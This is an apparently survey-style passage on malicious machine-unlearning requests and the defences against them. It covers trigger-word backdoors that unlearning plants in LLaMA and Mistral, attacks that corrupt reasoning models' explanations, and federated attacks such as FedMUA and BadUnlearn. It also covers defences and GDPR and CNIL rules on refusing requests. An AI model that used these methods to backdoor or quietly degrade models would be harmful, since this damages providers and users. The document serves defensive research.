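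This matters more if, as Ren and colleagues argue, unlearning doesn't erase the facts and the model instead memorises the forget text as a signal to respond as if it didn't know them. If someone asks an unlearned model about the book and the location of the Eiffel Tower in the same prompt, it may fail to answer either question. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this to a backdoor triggered by words from the forget text, which would mean that even an honest unlearning request installs one.

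An attacker can use a common word as the trigger. In the experiments, the attacker added "please" to about a third of the questions in one request, and "then" to about a third of the sentences in another. The inserted words made up 2.13% and 1.12% of the tokens, respectively, and the rest was ordinary forget text.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on two fairly small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained both on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, then unlearned 5% or 10% of it. They scored each model's answers by ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that it still gave in the right order.

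The experiments used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler form of ascent that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know".

After LLaMA unlearned 10% of the TOFU dataset by gradient difference, it scored 0.683 on test questions containing "please" if the unlearning request was honest, and 0.160 if it was malicious. On the same questions without "please", it scored 0.702 after the honest request and 0.752 after the malicious one, so an operator who tested only these questions would have no reason to suspect an attack.

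The scores varied widely between runs. When LLaMA unlearned 5% of TOFU by the same method, the score with "please" averaged 0.236 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.270. The attack was weaker on RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities. The attacker used the word "then" there, and the malicious request lowered scores on questions with that word by 15% to 31% on LLaMA and 27% to 51% on Mistral, relative to an honest request.

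Ren and colleagues also tried an outlier test that discards the third of the forget text with the highest loss. Averaged over the three methods, it raised the score with "please" from about 0.18 to 0.34 on LLaMA and from 0.09 to 0.18 on Mistral. After honest requests, the averages were 0.64 and 0.47, so the filter recovered less than half of the score lost to the attack. If the provider applied it to every request, it would also leave a third of each honest user's text in the model. Polite questions are unlikely to have unusually high loss, because they are common input for a language model.

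A provider might do better by testing the unlearned model's responses. The trigger has to be a common word to affect many users, so the provider could add each of the few hundred most common words to a set of ordinary questions and check whether the model's score drops. Ren and colleagues did not try this, and an attacker might evade the test by using a combination of words as the trigger.

### Limiting where forgetting applies

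The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose, scope-aware unlearning, doesn't try to find the trigger. It teaches the model to keep answering unrelated questions even when words from the forget text appear next to them. If $L_u$ is the loss that the provider's unlearning method normally minimises, the new objective is

$$\min_\theta\;L_u(\theta)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{train}}(y\mid x_f\oplus x;\theta)\big]$$

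where $x$ and $y$ are a question and answer from the retain set, $x_f$ is a question from the forget set, and $\oplus$ joins the two questions into one prompt. Here $\eta$ sets the weight of the added term. For example, the provider could join a question about the author of the forgotten book to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and train the model to answer "Paris". If the forget question contains "please", the model also learns that "please" is no reason to stop answering.

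The table shows the results when the models unlearned 10% of TOFU. The "scope" columns give scores after a malicious request when the provider used the added term.

| Model and method | With "please", honest request | With "please", malicious request | With "please", scope | Plain, malicious request | Plain, scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient difference | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
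| LLaMA, NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.763 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 | 0.574 | 0.689 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 | 0.378 | 0.410 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 | 0.584 | 0.438 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.515 | 0.455 |

On LLaMA, the added term undid all of the damage. On Mistral, it undid only a third to three quarters, and with NPO it lowered the score on plain questions from 0.584 to 0.438. The term can also weaken forgetting. With gradient difference on LLaMA, the score on questions the model was supposed to forget rose from 0.008 to 0.199.

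Continuing to train the unlearned model on clean data was a worse remedy. It raised the average score with "please" to 0.537 on LLaMA and 0.213 on Mistral, but it also raised the score on forgotten questions to more than 0.3 on both models. The model would therefore regain some of the information that a person had asked to have deleted.

Scope-aware unlearning is easy to add because it uses data the provider already has in each training batch. But Ren and colleagues used values of $\eta$ from 2 to 40 in different experiments, so a provider would have to tune $\eta$. They report results for the method only under attack, so its effect on honest requests is unknown. They also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could write the forget text to counter the added term.

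### Changed answers and changed reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may read it to decide whether to trust the answer. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that a malicious unlearning request can change both the reasoning and the answer. In the main test, two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was wrong and another language model rated the reasoning as consistent with that answer.

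Chen and colleagues tested unlearning requests made up of either chosen genuine data or altered data. Both kinds did more damage than random requests of the same size, and those with altered data did the most. When requests covered 5% of the training data, those with altered data succeeded three times as often on one model as those with random alterations.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues damaged a smaller model's reasoning while leaving its answers intact, so a provider who checks only final answers would miss the change. They also attacked an ordinary language model, Mistral 7B, with deletions chosen from its genuine training data. Mistral's text score on the attacker's targets fell by nearly 100%, compared with about 38% after random deletions. They tested no defences, and their main experiments used only 20 target examples.

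### Requests that contain only a name

In *From Anchors to Supervision*, the user supplies only a name, perhaps with a short description, and the provider builds the forget set. The method, called MAGE, needs neither the original training data nor an outside source such as Wikipedia.

To unlearn Taylor Swift, for instance, the provider asks the model about her ten times and records which people, songs and other items it mentions. Each item $v$ gets a score

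$$s(v)=\frac{\text{number of answers that mention }v}{\text{number of answers}}$$

The provider keeps items that score above a threshold, which was 0.2 for real celebrities. A song that appears in four of ten answers scores 0.4 and stays, while one that appears once scores 0.1 and is dropped as probable noise. The provider then asks the model how each remaining item relates to Taylor Swift, which may reveal more items. This produces a graph linking the items that the model tends to produce together.

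The provider has the model use this graph to write questions whose answer is Taylor Swift, and these become the forget set. The provider can also generate questions about related people, such as Ed Sheeran, and train the model to keep answering them correctly. Building the graph took an average of 88 rounds of questioning for a real celebrity, with up to ten queries in each round.

On eight celebrities from RWKU, MAGE worked about as well as forget sets built from Wikipedia. With NPO, Llama 2 7B's score on questions about the targets fell from 0.678 to 0.330, but its scores also fell on questions about related people, from 0.690 to 0.404, and on a general trivia test, from 0.406 to 0.166. These runs didn't train on the questions about related people. When the provider used those questions with gradient difference, the score on related people was 0.584, but the score on the targets fell only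 to 0.486.

MAGE did less well on TOFU's invented authors. With gradient ascent, it lowered the score on the forget set from 0.949 to 0.450, while the benchmark's own forget text lowered it to 0.071. The model had learned about these authors only from a small set of questions, so it recalled fewer connections between facts. A model may have similarly limited knowledge of people who aren't famous, and they presumably make many privacy requests.

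If the provider builds the forget set this way, an attacker can't add "please" to it, alter its sentences or insert someone else's records. Honest users also don't have to upload the sensitive text they want removed. The provider should still write or check the short description, because the user controls that text too.

A name alone doesn't show who is asking. A company could submit the name of a rival's product, or a politician's opponent could submit the politician's name. The provider would then build an accurate forget set for a request it should have refused. The provider has to check the requester's identity or authority separately, and *From Anchors to Supervision* says providers must verify authorisation. Shared names are another problem because the model's answers may mix details from different people's lives.

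An attacker could also use planted data to influence what the model recalls. Suppose someone publishes many web pages before training that link their own name to a competitor's product. They could later make a truthful request to have their name forgotten, and MAGE might include the product in the forget set. This is a prediction, since *From Anchors to Supervision* tests neither malicious requests nor false claims to a name. The losses on related people suggest the attack is worth testing, because even a well-built forget set can harm more than its target.

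### Malicious requests in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant, called a client, keeps its own data. A server sends every client the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the resulting updates, often by averaging them. This repeats for many rounds. When a client wants some of its data unlearned, it can train its local model without that data and send the new version to the server.

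In federated learning, the server can't compare a removal request with stored training examples, because it has none. It receives only an update, which contains one number for each of the model's weights. The attacker may also send malicious updates while the server is carrying out someone else's removal request. Checking requests wouldn't catch those updates, because the attacker hasn't made a request.

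*FedMUA* deals with malicious unlearning requests. In its main example, several banks train a credit-rating model together, and one of them, the attacker, wants the model to give a low rating to a particular customer of another bank. The attacker doesn't know the shared model's design or weights. It picks the examples in its own data that most affect the customer's rating. Deleting them has little effect, partly because the other banks' data also affect the rating, so the attacker instead asks to unlearn altered features of those examples. This is meant to remove more information from the shared model than an honest request would.

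The attack achieved a success rate of up to 80% with only 0.3% malicious requests. *FedMUA* limits the share of the attacker's own training data that the attacker can alter. If the 0.3% refers to that share, a bank with 10,000 records would alter 30 of them. Overall accuracy would be a poor warning sign, because the attacker wants predictions for everyone except the target to stay the same.

The defence in *FedMUA* shrinks unusually large updates. It relies on the finding that, on three datasets, malicious clients sent much larger updates than honest clients in the first training rounds.

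Suppose nine of ten clients send updates of length 1 and the tenth, an attacker, sends an update of length 10. When the server averages them, the attacker contributes a vector of length 1, which is more than the other nine can contribute together. If the server limits every update to a length of 2, the attacker contributes only 0.2. But an attacker who can send updates of length 2 in the same direction for five rounds still contributes a total of 1.

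Shrinking an update is less severe than rejecting it, but it could still harm an honest client. A bank with unusual customers might need a large update to remove their data, and shrinking that update would leave some of the data's influence in the model. The server would have to allow the bank more rounds to finish the removal, which would also help an attacker who spreads a malicious change over many rounds.

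### Malicious updates during unlearning

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens after a server discovers that some clients have poisoned the model. The server removes those clients and then tries to undo their influence. It could retrain from scratch with the remaining clients, but this takes a lot of computation. FedRecover, a method that needs less computation, replays the original training with estimated updates and requests exact ones from the clients only in some rounds.

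The BadUnlearn attack uses malicious clients that behaved normally during training and so escaped removal. When the server requests updates to rebuild the model, these clients send updates designed to keep it close to the poisoned one. The poison appears to have been removed, but the model barely changes.

UnlearnGuard, the defence proposed in the same paper, also starts from stored records. For each round $t$ of the original training, the server keeps the model's weights $\tilde w^t$ and the update $\tilde g_i^t$ from each client $i$. During unlearning, the weights $w^t$ are different because the malicious clients are gone, so the server estimates what the client would now send:

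$$\bar g_i^t=\tilde g_i^t+H_i^t\,(w^t-\tilde w^t)$$

The matrix $H_i^t$ describes how fast the client's gradient changes as the weights change, and the server approximates its effect using recent rounds. Suppose a model has one weight, the client sent a gradient of 0.5 when the weight was 2, and the gradient increases by 0.3 per unit increase in the weight. If the weight is now 1, the server estimates the gradient as 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 2) = 0.2.

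These estimates can be wrong, so the server checks each one against the client's past behaviour. The distance version accepts the estimate if

$$\max_{t_1}\lVert\bar g_i^t-\tilde g_i^{t_1}\rVert\;\le\;\max_{t_2,t_3}\lVert\tilde g_i^{t_2}-\tilde g_i^{t_3}\rVert$$

where $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ range over the current round and the $r$ rounds before it, with $r=5$ in the experiments. The estimate may not be farther from any stored update than the two most distant stored updates are from each other. If a client's stored updates were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, the largest gap is 0.3. An estimate of 0.95 passes because it is at most 0.15 from any of them. An estimate of 1.3 fails because it is 0.5 from the lowest.

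The filter applies a distance test to the server's estimates. When an estimate fails, the server asks the client for an exact update, which enters the model without this test. Much of the protection must come from requesting fewer updates, since a malicious client can't send a false one in a round when the server doesn't ask. Every client still sends exact updates in the first $r$ rounds.

Distance alone can accept an estimate that points the wrong way. Suppose two stored updates were (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart. An estimate of (−0.5, 0) is only 1.8 from each, so it passes. But the server subtracts updates from the weights, so both stored updates moved the first weight down, while the estimate moves it up. Wang and colleagues therefore add a version that compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite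 ones. They describe it as accepting an estimate whose direction matches the client's history, but the condition they print is

$$\max_{t_1}\cos(\bar g_i^t,\tilde g_i^{t_1})\;\le\;\max_{t_2,t_3}\cos(\tilde g_i^{t_2},\tilde g_i^{t_3})$$

This doesn't fit the description. Nothing prevents $t_2$ and $t_3$ from being the same round, in which case the right side is 1 and every estimate passes. A rule that fits the description would be

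$$\min_{t_1}\cos(\bar g_i^t,\tilde g_i^{t_1})\;\ge\;\min_{t_2,t_3}\cos(\tilde g_i^{t_2},\tilde g_i^{t_3})$$

In the example, the stored updates have a similarity of 0 to each other and the estimate has a similarity of −0.71 to each of them, so this rule would reject the estimate. It is unclear which rule produced the published results.

The direction version also rescales the update to the median length of the client's recent stored updates:

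$$\bar g_i^t\leftarrow\frac{\bar g_i^t}{\lVert\bar g_i^t\rVert}\cdot\operatorname{median}\big\{\lVert\tilde g_i^{t-r}\rVert,\ldots,\lVert\tilde g_i^t\rVert\big\}$$

If the server also rescales the exact updates, a malicious client can choose the direction of its reply but can't make it unusually long.

### What the UnlearnGuard theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that UnlearnGuard stays close to retraining from scratch. If $\ddot w^t$ are the weights that retraining would give in round $t$, then

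$$\lVert w^t-\ddot w^t\rVert\le\rho^t\lVert w^0-\ddot w^0\rVert+\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\eta M,\qquad\rho=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $M$ is an upper bound on the error of the estimates, and $\mu$ measures how strongly each client's loss curves. The first term shrinks to zero over time. For small steps, the second term approaches about $2M/\mu$, so with $M=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$ the two models end up at most about 0.2 apart.

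The proof for UnlearnGuard requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks like the one in the experiments. It also assumes that the server found every malicious client during training and that each exact update is the client's true gradient. A client that carries out BadUnlearn violates that last assumption. The theorem limits the error from estimating honest clients' updates but not the harm from dishonest clients, despite the claim that UnlearnGuard is provably robust to BadUnlearn.

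### Tests of UnlearnGuard

The experimental evidence is stronger. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of which poisoned the training. The server removed those 20, and 16 of the remaining 80 carried out BadUnlearn. The table gives the share of test digits that the model got wrong. The median and trimmed mean combine updates in ways that limit the effect of extreme values.

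| How the server combines updates | Poisoned model | Retrained from scratch | FedRecover under BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 7% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 6% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

After unlearning with FedRecover, the model was about as bad as the poisoned one. The direction version of UnlearnGuard came within 2 points of retraining in every row. When the original poison was a backdoor and the server averaged updates, BadUnlearn kept the attack success rate at 98% with FedRecover, while both versions of UnlearnGuard reduced it to 1% or less.

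Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the filters, the other clients' updates and how the server combines them. The error rate was at most 16% with the distance version and at most 8% with the direction version, close to the results for BadUnlearn. Few defences against malicious requests have been tested this way. But the test used MNIST, an easy dataset, so it doesn't show whether the filters would work on a harder one, where honest updates may vary more.

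UnlearnGuard removes whole clients and lets no one choose which features to unlearn, so it doesn't address the attack in *FedMUA*. A server that also accepts partial requests would need a separate check for them.

It also needs a lot of storage, because the server keeps every client's update from every round. The MNIST experiments took up to 200 gigabytes for 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, or about 1 megabyte per update. At four bytes per weight, that corresponds to a model with about 250,000 weights. A model with a billion weights would need about 800 terabytes for the same number of clients and rounds.

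## What to do with a flagged request, and how to limit damage

A provider that flags a request can refuse it, ask for proof, delete the stored data but delay the model update, retrain exactly, or test the update on a copy of the model. When malicious requests are rare, most flags are wrong. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 9 malicious requests and 500 honest ones, so whatever the provider does next will mostly affect honest people.

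### When the law allows a refusal

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, lets people have their personal data erased by the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of Europe's data protection authorities, lists the limits of this right in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection, unlawful processing, or data that the controller no longer needs. The controller can refuse under five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Damage to a model is not an exception, though a research institute might argue that deletion would seriously impair its work.

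Article 12(5) of the GDPR also lets a controller refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The controller has to demonstrate this, so the requester doesn't have to prove good faith.

Under Article 12(6), a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity can ask for the information needed to confirm it. This helps when someone submits another person's name or records, but not when an attacker contributed the data under their own name. CNIL, the French data protection authority, similarly says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that a provider can ask for proof that the data belong to the requester only if it has reasonable doubts. The provider can use extra information from the requester, such as a photograph, only to handle the request, so it probably couldn't collect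 these photographs to train a detector.

British guidance mentions malicious requests more directly. In *Your right to get your data deleted*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a request that clearly has no real purpose except to harass or disrupt. The organisation can refuse it but must justify the refusal. Another ICO page, *Manifestly unfounded and excessive requests*, written for law enforcement, says that malicious intent can make a request manifestly unfounded, but the organisation needs evidence.

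### Proving that a request is abusive

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how to prove abuse in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). A man living in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter, and thirteen days later he asked for access to his personal data. The optician refused, claiming that the man routinely made such requests to demand compensation.

The Court ruled that even a first request can be excessive, but only in exceptional cases. The controller has to show that the request meets the formal conditions without serving the purpose of the right, and that the person artificially created those conditions to gain an advantage. Similar requests to other companies can count as evidence if other relevant material supports it.

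The case concerned access to data, but Article 12(5) also covers erasure, so a court would probably apply a similar test. An attacker who contributes mitigation examples to withdraw them later resembles the man as the optician described him. The circumstances the Court listed as relevant include whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, and how soon the request followed. A provider could look for evidence of these in its contribution records. It would find it harder to refuse an attacker who requests the deletion of selected genuine photographs, because that person does want the photographs removed, which is the purpose of the right to erasure.

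A statistical flag has no settled legal standing. Neither the judgment nor CNIL's guidance discusses detector scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union expects a controller to demonstrate abuse "unequivocally", and a flag that is right fewer than 2 times in 100 can't meet that standard alone. It could still give the provider a reason to check the account's history.

Rejecting every request above a threshold would be especially risky. The EDPB criticises controllers that apply exceptions automatically instead of assessing each case, and recommends that they record their reasons and involve legal staff. Violations of the right to erasure can lead to fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

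Many organisations receive few enough requests to review each one. Of the 764 controllers that answered the EDPB's survey, about 70% received fewer than ten erasure requests a year. The survey covered public bodies and businesses of many kinds, so AI developers may receive more. But a provider that receives so few would also have too few past honest requests to set a detector's threshold.

### Deleting the stored data first

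CNIL distinguishes between deleting data from a training dataset and deleting it from a model. The GDPR applies to the model only if the model isn't anonymous, for instance because someone can extract personal data from it. CNIL recommends that the provider tell requesters how it has interpreted their request, particularly if the model won't change immediately.

A provider normally has one month to respond to a request. It can take two more months if the number or complexity of requests justifies the delay and it informs the requester. CNIL accepts periodic retraining that handles many requests at once. If the next retraining is too far away, the provider can filter personal data out of the system's answers in the meantime. A filter doesn't change the weights, so an attacker can't use it to damage them. But filtering is mainly useful for systems that generate text or images, because a classifier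 that outputs only "cat" or "dog" has little to filter.

CNIL prefers filters that detect personal data in general over filters that use a list of people who have objected. A filter that uses such a list can change the pattern of a model's answers enough to reveal who is on the list.

If the provider deletes the stored data before using gradient ascent to update the model, it will have only the uploaded copy to unlearn, which could have been altered. It can avoid this by retraining without the data instead, or by keeping the original under restriction (stored but not in ordinary use) until the update. The EDPB suggests restriction for requests that a controller is still assessing.

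Exact retraining takes much less computation when requests are handled in batches. If one training run takes half an hour, as with the ResNet-50 described earlier, a provider could handle all 509 flagged requests in that single run, whereas retraining for each one separately would take about ten and a half days. The 500 honest users would wait longer, but their data would still be deleted. Retraining wouldn't stop an attacker who planted poisoned data earlier or who requested the deletion of genuine examples chosen to change one prediction.

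For a large language model, even one retraining may cost too much. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data against the cost of complying. If a public figure asks to be removed from a model that correctly describes what public figures do, the provider can in principle refuse if retraining is very expensive. But if an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, the provider must in principle offer a solution. CNIL warns that as unlearning methods improve, providers may have to accept some requests they can refuse today.

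### Testing an update before release

A provider can keep the current model in service while it applies the update to a copy. It then compares the two models on held-out data (examples it never used for training) and releases the copy only if its accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance.

Even without an attacker, approximate unlearning can fail badly enough to justify this test. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak removed random training examples with two approximate methods. Fisher unlearning adds noise to the weights, scaled by how sensitive the model's predictions are to each one. After it removed 5% of CIFAR-10, the model gave every picture the same label, so its accuracy was 10%. Influence unlearning uses influence functions to estimate how the weights should change. After it removed 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 52% to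 94% depending on the settings.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence against the requester, and the provider can discard the update without rejecting the request.

Average accuracy can hide a targeted attack. Suppose a provider tests its model on 10,000 held-out photographs, and the model labels 9,500 correctly. Fifty of the photographs show kingfishers, and it gets 47 of those right. After an attack, it gets every kingfisher wrong and everything else stays the same:

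$$\frac{9{,}500}{10{,}000}=95.00\%\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{9{,}453}{10{,}000}=94.53\%$$

Accuracy on kingfishers has fallen from 94% to zero, but overall accuracy has fallen by less than half a percentage point. Small honest requests can easily change accuracy by more than that under gradient ascent, so the provider would have no reason to suspect an attack.

Testing each group separately would reveal this attack, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If the 10,000 photographs form 200 groups of 50, and an honest update has a 1% chance of failing the test for any one group, about 87% of honest updates will fail at least one test, assuming the results are independent. The provider could set a looser tolerance, such as rejecting an update only if a group loses half its correct answers. That would still catch the attack on kingfishers, but not one that made the model miss a quarter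 of them.

Some attacks don't target a group that the provider can test. An attacker may want the model to misidentify one particular face, which the held-out data probably doesn't include. A backdoor also goes unnoticed unless some of the test pictures contain the trigger. The provider can add known high-risk cases to the test data, such as the politician's picture in Di and colleagues' example, but it has to guess what the attacker will target.

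The provider also needs test data it can trust. If users contributed the data, an attacker could have planted examples in it to hide the damage. The provider should keep the test results private, because Huang and colleagues' black-box attack relies on learning the loss after a trial unlearning. Even a pass or fail result gives an attacker some information if they can submit many requests.

### Rolling back a released update

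If a provider discovers the harm after release, it can restore an earlier version of the model. But that version may still reflect data that other people have since asked to delete. Suppose the provider saves its weights every night, accepts a malicious request on the 6th and an honest one on the 8th, and notices the damage on the 10th. Restoring the weights from the night of the 5th removes the damage but also undoes the honest deletion.

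The provider therefore needs a record of every accepted request so that it can repeat the honest deletions before releasing the restored model. For databases, the EDPB similarly advises organisations that don't delete data from their back-ups to keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, apply them again after restoring a system.

Old weights may also contain personal data, so a provider can't assume it may keep them indefinitely. CNIL recommends encouraging recipients to delete earlier versions of a model or replace them with the latest one. A short retention period would limit the privacy risk, but if an attack went unnoticed for longer than that period, the provider would have no weights from before the attack to restore.

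Rolling back after a camouflaged poisoning attack restores the influence of the mitigation examples, which hides the poison again but doesn't remove it. The provider still has to find the poisoned examples in its training set. If it retrains without the mitigation examples but leaves the poisoned ones in, the harm returns.

### Replacing deleted examples with similar ones

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a method they call healing, which repairs a model after unlearning. After unlearning an example, the provider trains the model on a similar real example held in reserve. They suggest two ways to build the reserve.

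The first uses a general spare set:

1. Before training, the provider sets aside $k$ randomly chosen examples and trains on the rest.
2. When someone asks to delete an example $z$, the provider unlearns it and finds the most similar spare, $z^*$.
3. If the distance $d(z,z^*)$ is below a limit $\delta$, the provider trains on $z^*$ and removes it from the reserve.

Suppose the three nearest spares to a deleted photograph are at distances 2, 5 and 9, and a replacement must be within 4. The provider uses the spare at distance 2. If someone then deletes an almost identical photograph, the nearest remaining spare is about 5 away, too far to be a replacement. An attacker could use up the relevant spares by deleting many similar examples.

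The second procedure gives each training example its own replacement, or twin, in advance. This takes a lot of extra data, so Jasiorski and colleagues suggest using it only for important examples or ones people are likely to withdraw. A provider could also wait to train on an example until it has found a twin.

They measured similarity in four ways: Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance on pixels, and cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance on the trained model's features. They used all four on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but skipped Mahalanobis distance on pixels for AFHQ, a dataset of large pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals.

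In the main experiment, they trained on 70% of each training set and kept 30% as the reserve. They unlearned 25 pictures from one class, then trained the model further on the remaining data, with or without 25 twins added. The table gives accuracy after this further training, which lasted five epochs for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and two for AFHQ.

| Dataset | Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best after healing | Worst after healing | Retrained from scratch | Best training data |
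|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fisher | 84.4% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.9% | With twins |
| MNIST | Influence | 90.2% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | With twins |
| CIFAR-10 | Fisher | 66.8% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 91.0% | With twins |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence | 80.3% | 91.2% | 88.1% | 91.0% | Remaining data only |
| AFHQ | Fisher | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.4% | With twins |
| AFHQ | Influence | 91.7% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.4% | Remaining data only |

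Accuracy recovered in every case, but the twins may have contributed little. On CIFAR-10, training used 25 twins and about 35,000 remaining pictures, and training on the remaining pictures alone also worked well. Twins gave the best result in four of the six cases, but each case compared three or four sets of twins with only one run without them. If twins made no difference, one of the sets would still come first in 4.7 of the six cases on average.

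A harder test on MNIST gives twins somewhat more support. Jasiorski and colleagues unlearned the 25 pictures with the worst raw model scores and compared twins with randomly chosen spares.

| Unlearning method | Further training | After unlearning | Best twins | Worst twins | Random spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 1 epoch | 78.2% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Fisher | 5 epochs | 78.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
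| Influence | 1 epoch | 11.7% | 74.7% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| Influence | 5 epochs | 11.7% | 87.7% | 80.2% | 92.7% |

Every set of twins beat the random spares in two cases, but the random spares beat every set of twins in the last case. Retraining from scratch gave 98.7%, so neither kind of replacement fully repaired the model after influence unlearning.

Jasiorski and colleagues write that healing can protect a model particularly well after exact unlearning, but they report results only for the two approximate methods. They also didn't test healing against planted data or an attack on one chosen prediction. Healing could even strengthen a backdoor if the deleted picture contains a trigger, because the most similar spare might be a poisoned picture with the same trigger and the attacker's label.

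### Does healing bring back deleted information?

One objection to healing is that training on data similar to the deleted data restores part of what the provider removed. Jasiorski and colleagues accept this, calling it a paradox and describing healing as a step towards reversing the changes that unlearning makes. They reply that healing has a different purpose, which is to protect the model when the provider has to accept a deletion it doesn't want. They even mention cases in which unlearning would satisfy formal requirements without really removing knowledge.

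That reply won't satisfy someone who wants their information removed, but some replacements have a better defence. If a user deletes a photograph of a deer, the provider can still teach the model about deer from other people's photographs. Exact retraining then produces a model that was never trained on the deleted photograph, although the choice of replacement depended on it.

This defence fails if the replacement shows the same person or repeats the same private fact. A portrait taken a second after the original would be a close twin, but it is also the requester's personal data, and the deletion request may cover it. A provider would have to exclude such twins, which a distance measure alone can't do. Approximate unlearning can also leave traces of the original in the model, and further training on a close match might strengthen them. Jasiorski and colleagues measured only accuracy after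 healing, so their results don't show how often the model retains the deleted examples.

### What each response needs

The table compares the operator's responses with three of the detection methods.

| Measure | Stored training data | Spare data | Computing time | Trusted test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof | Contribution records help | No | Very little | No |
| Delay the update and filter answers | No | No | Little | To check the filter |
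| Retrain exactly | Yes | No | High, but batches share it | No |
| Test an approximate update, with rollback | Depends on the unlearning method | No | Low for one gradient step, plus testing | Yes |
| Heal with spare examples | Yes, in the published tests | Yes | A few epochs of training | To check the repair |
| Detect with exact hashes | Hashes only | No | Very little | No |
| Detect isolated medoids | Yes | No | High for large classes | No |
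| Detect uncertain predictions | No | No | One query per example | No, but it needs a threshold |

The harm from a mistake also depends on how the provider responds. If it refuses every flagged request, each false alarm denies an honest person their deletion, whereas retraining wastes only time and computing. Qian and colleagues' defence, which unlearns isolated medoids, may remove useful data from people who made no request.

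A provider with stored data can look up the original, retrain in batches and test each batch before release, without first deciding who is malicious. The server that Hu and colleagues studied keeps a test set but no training data, so it has fewer options. Testing each class separately could still reveal their attack, because the pushed airplane pictures did far more damage to that class than an honest request did. The server could then restore the old model, but it would have to ask the developer to retrain to complete the deletion.
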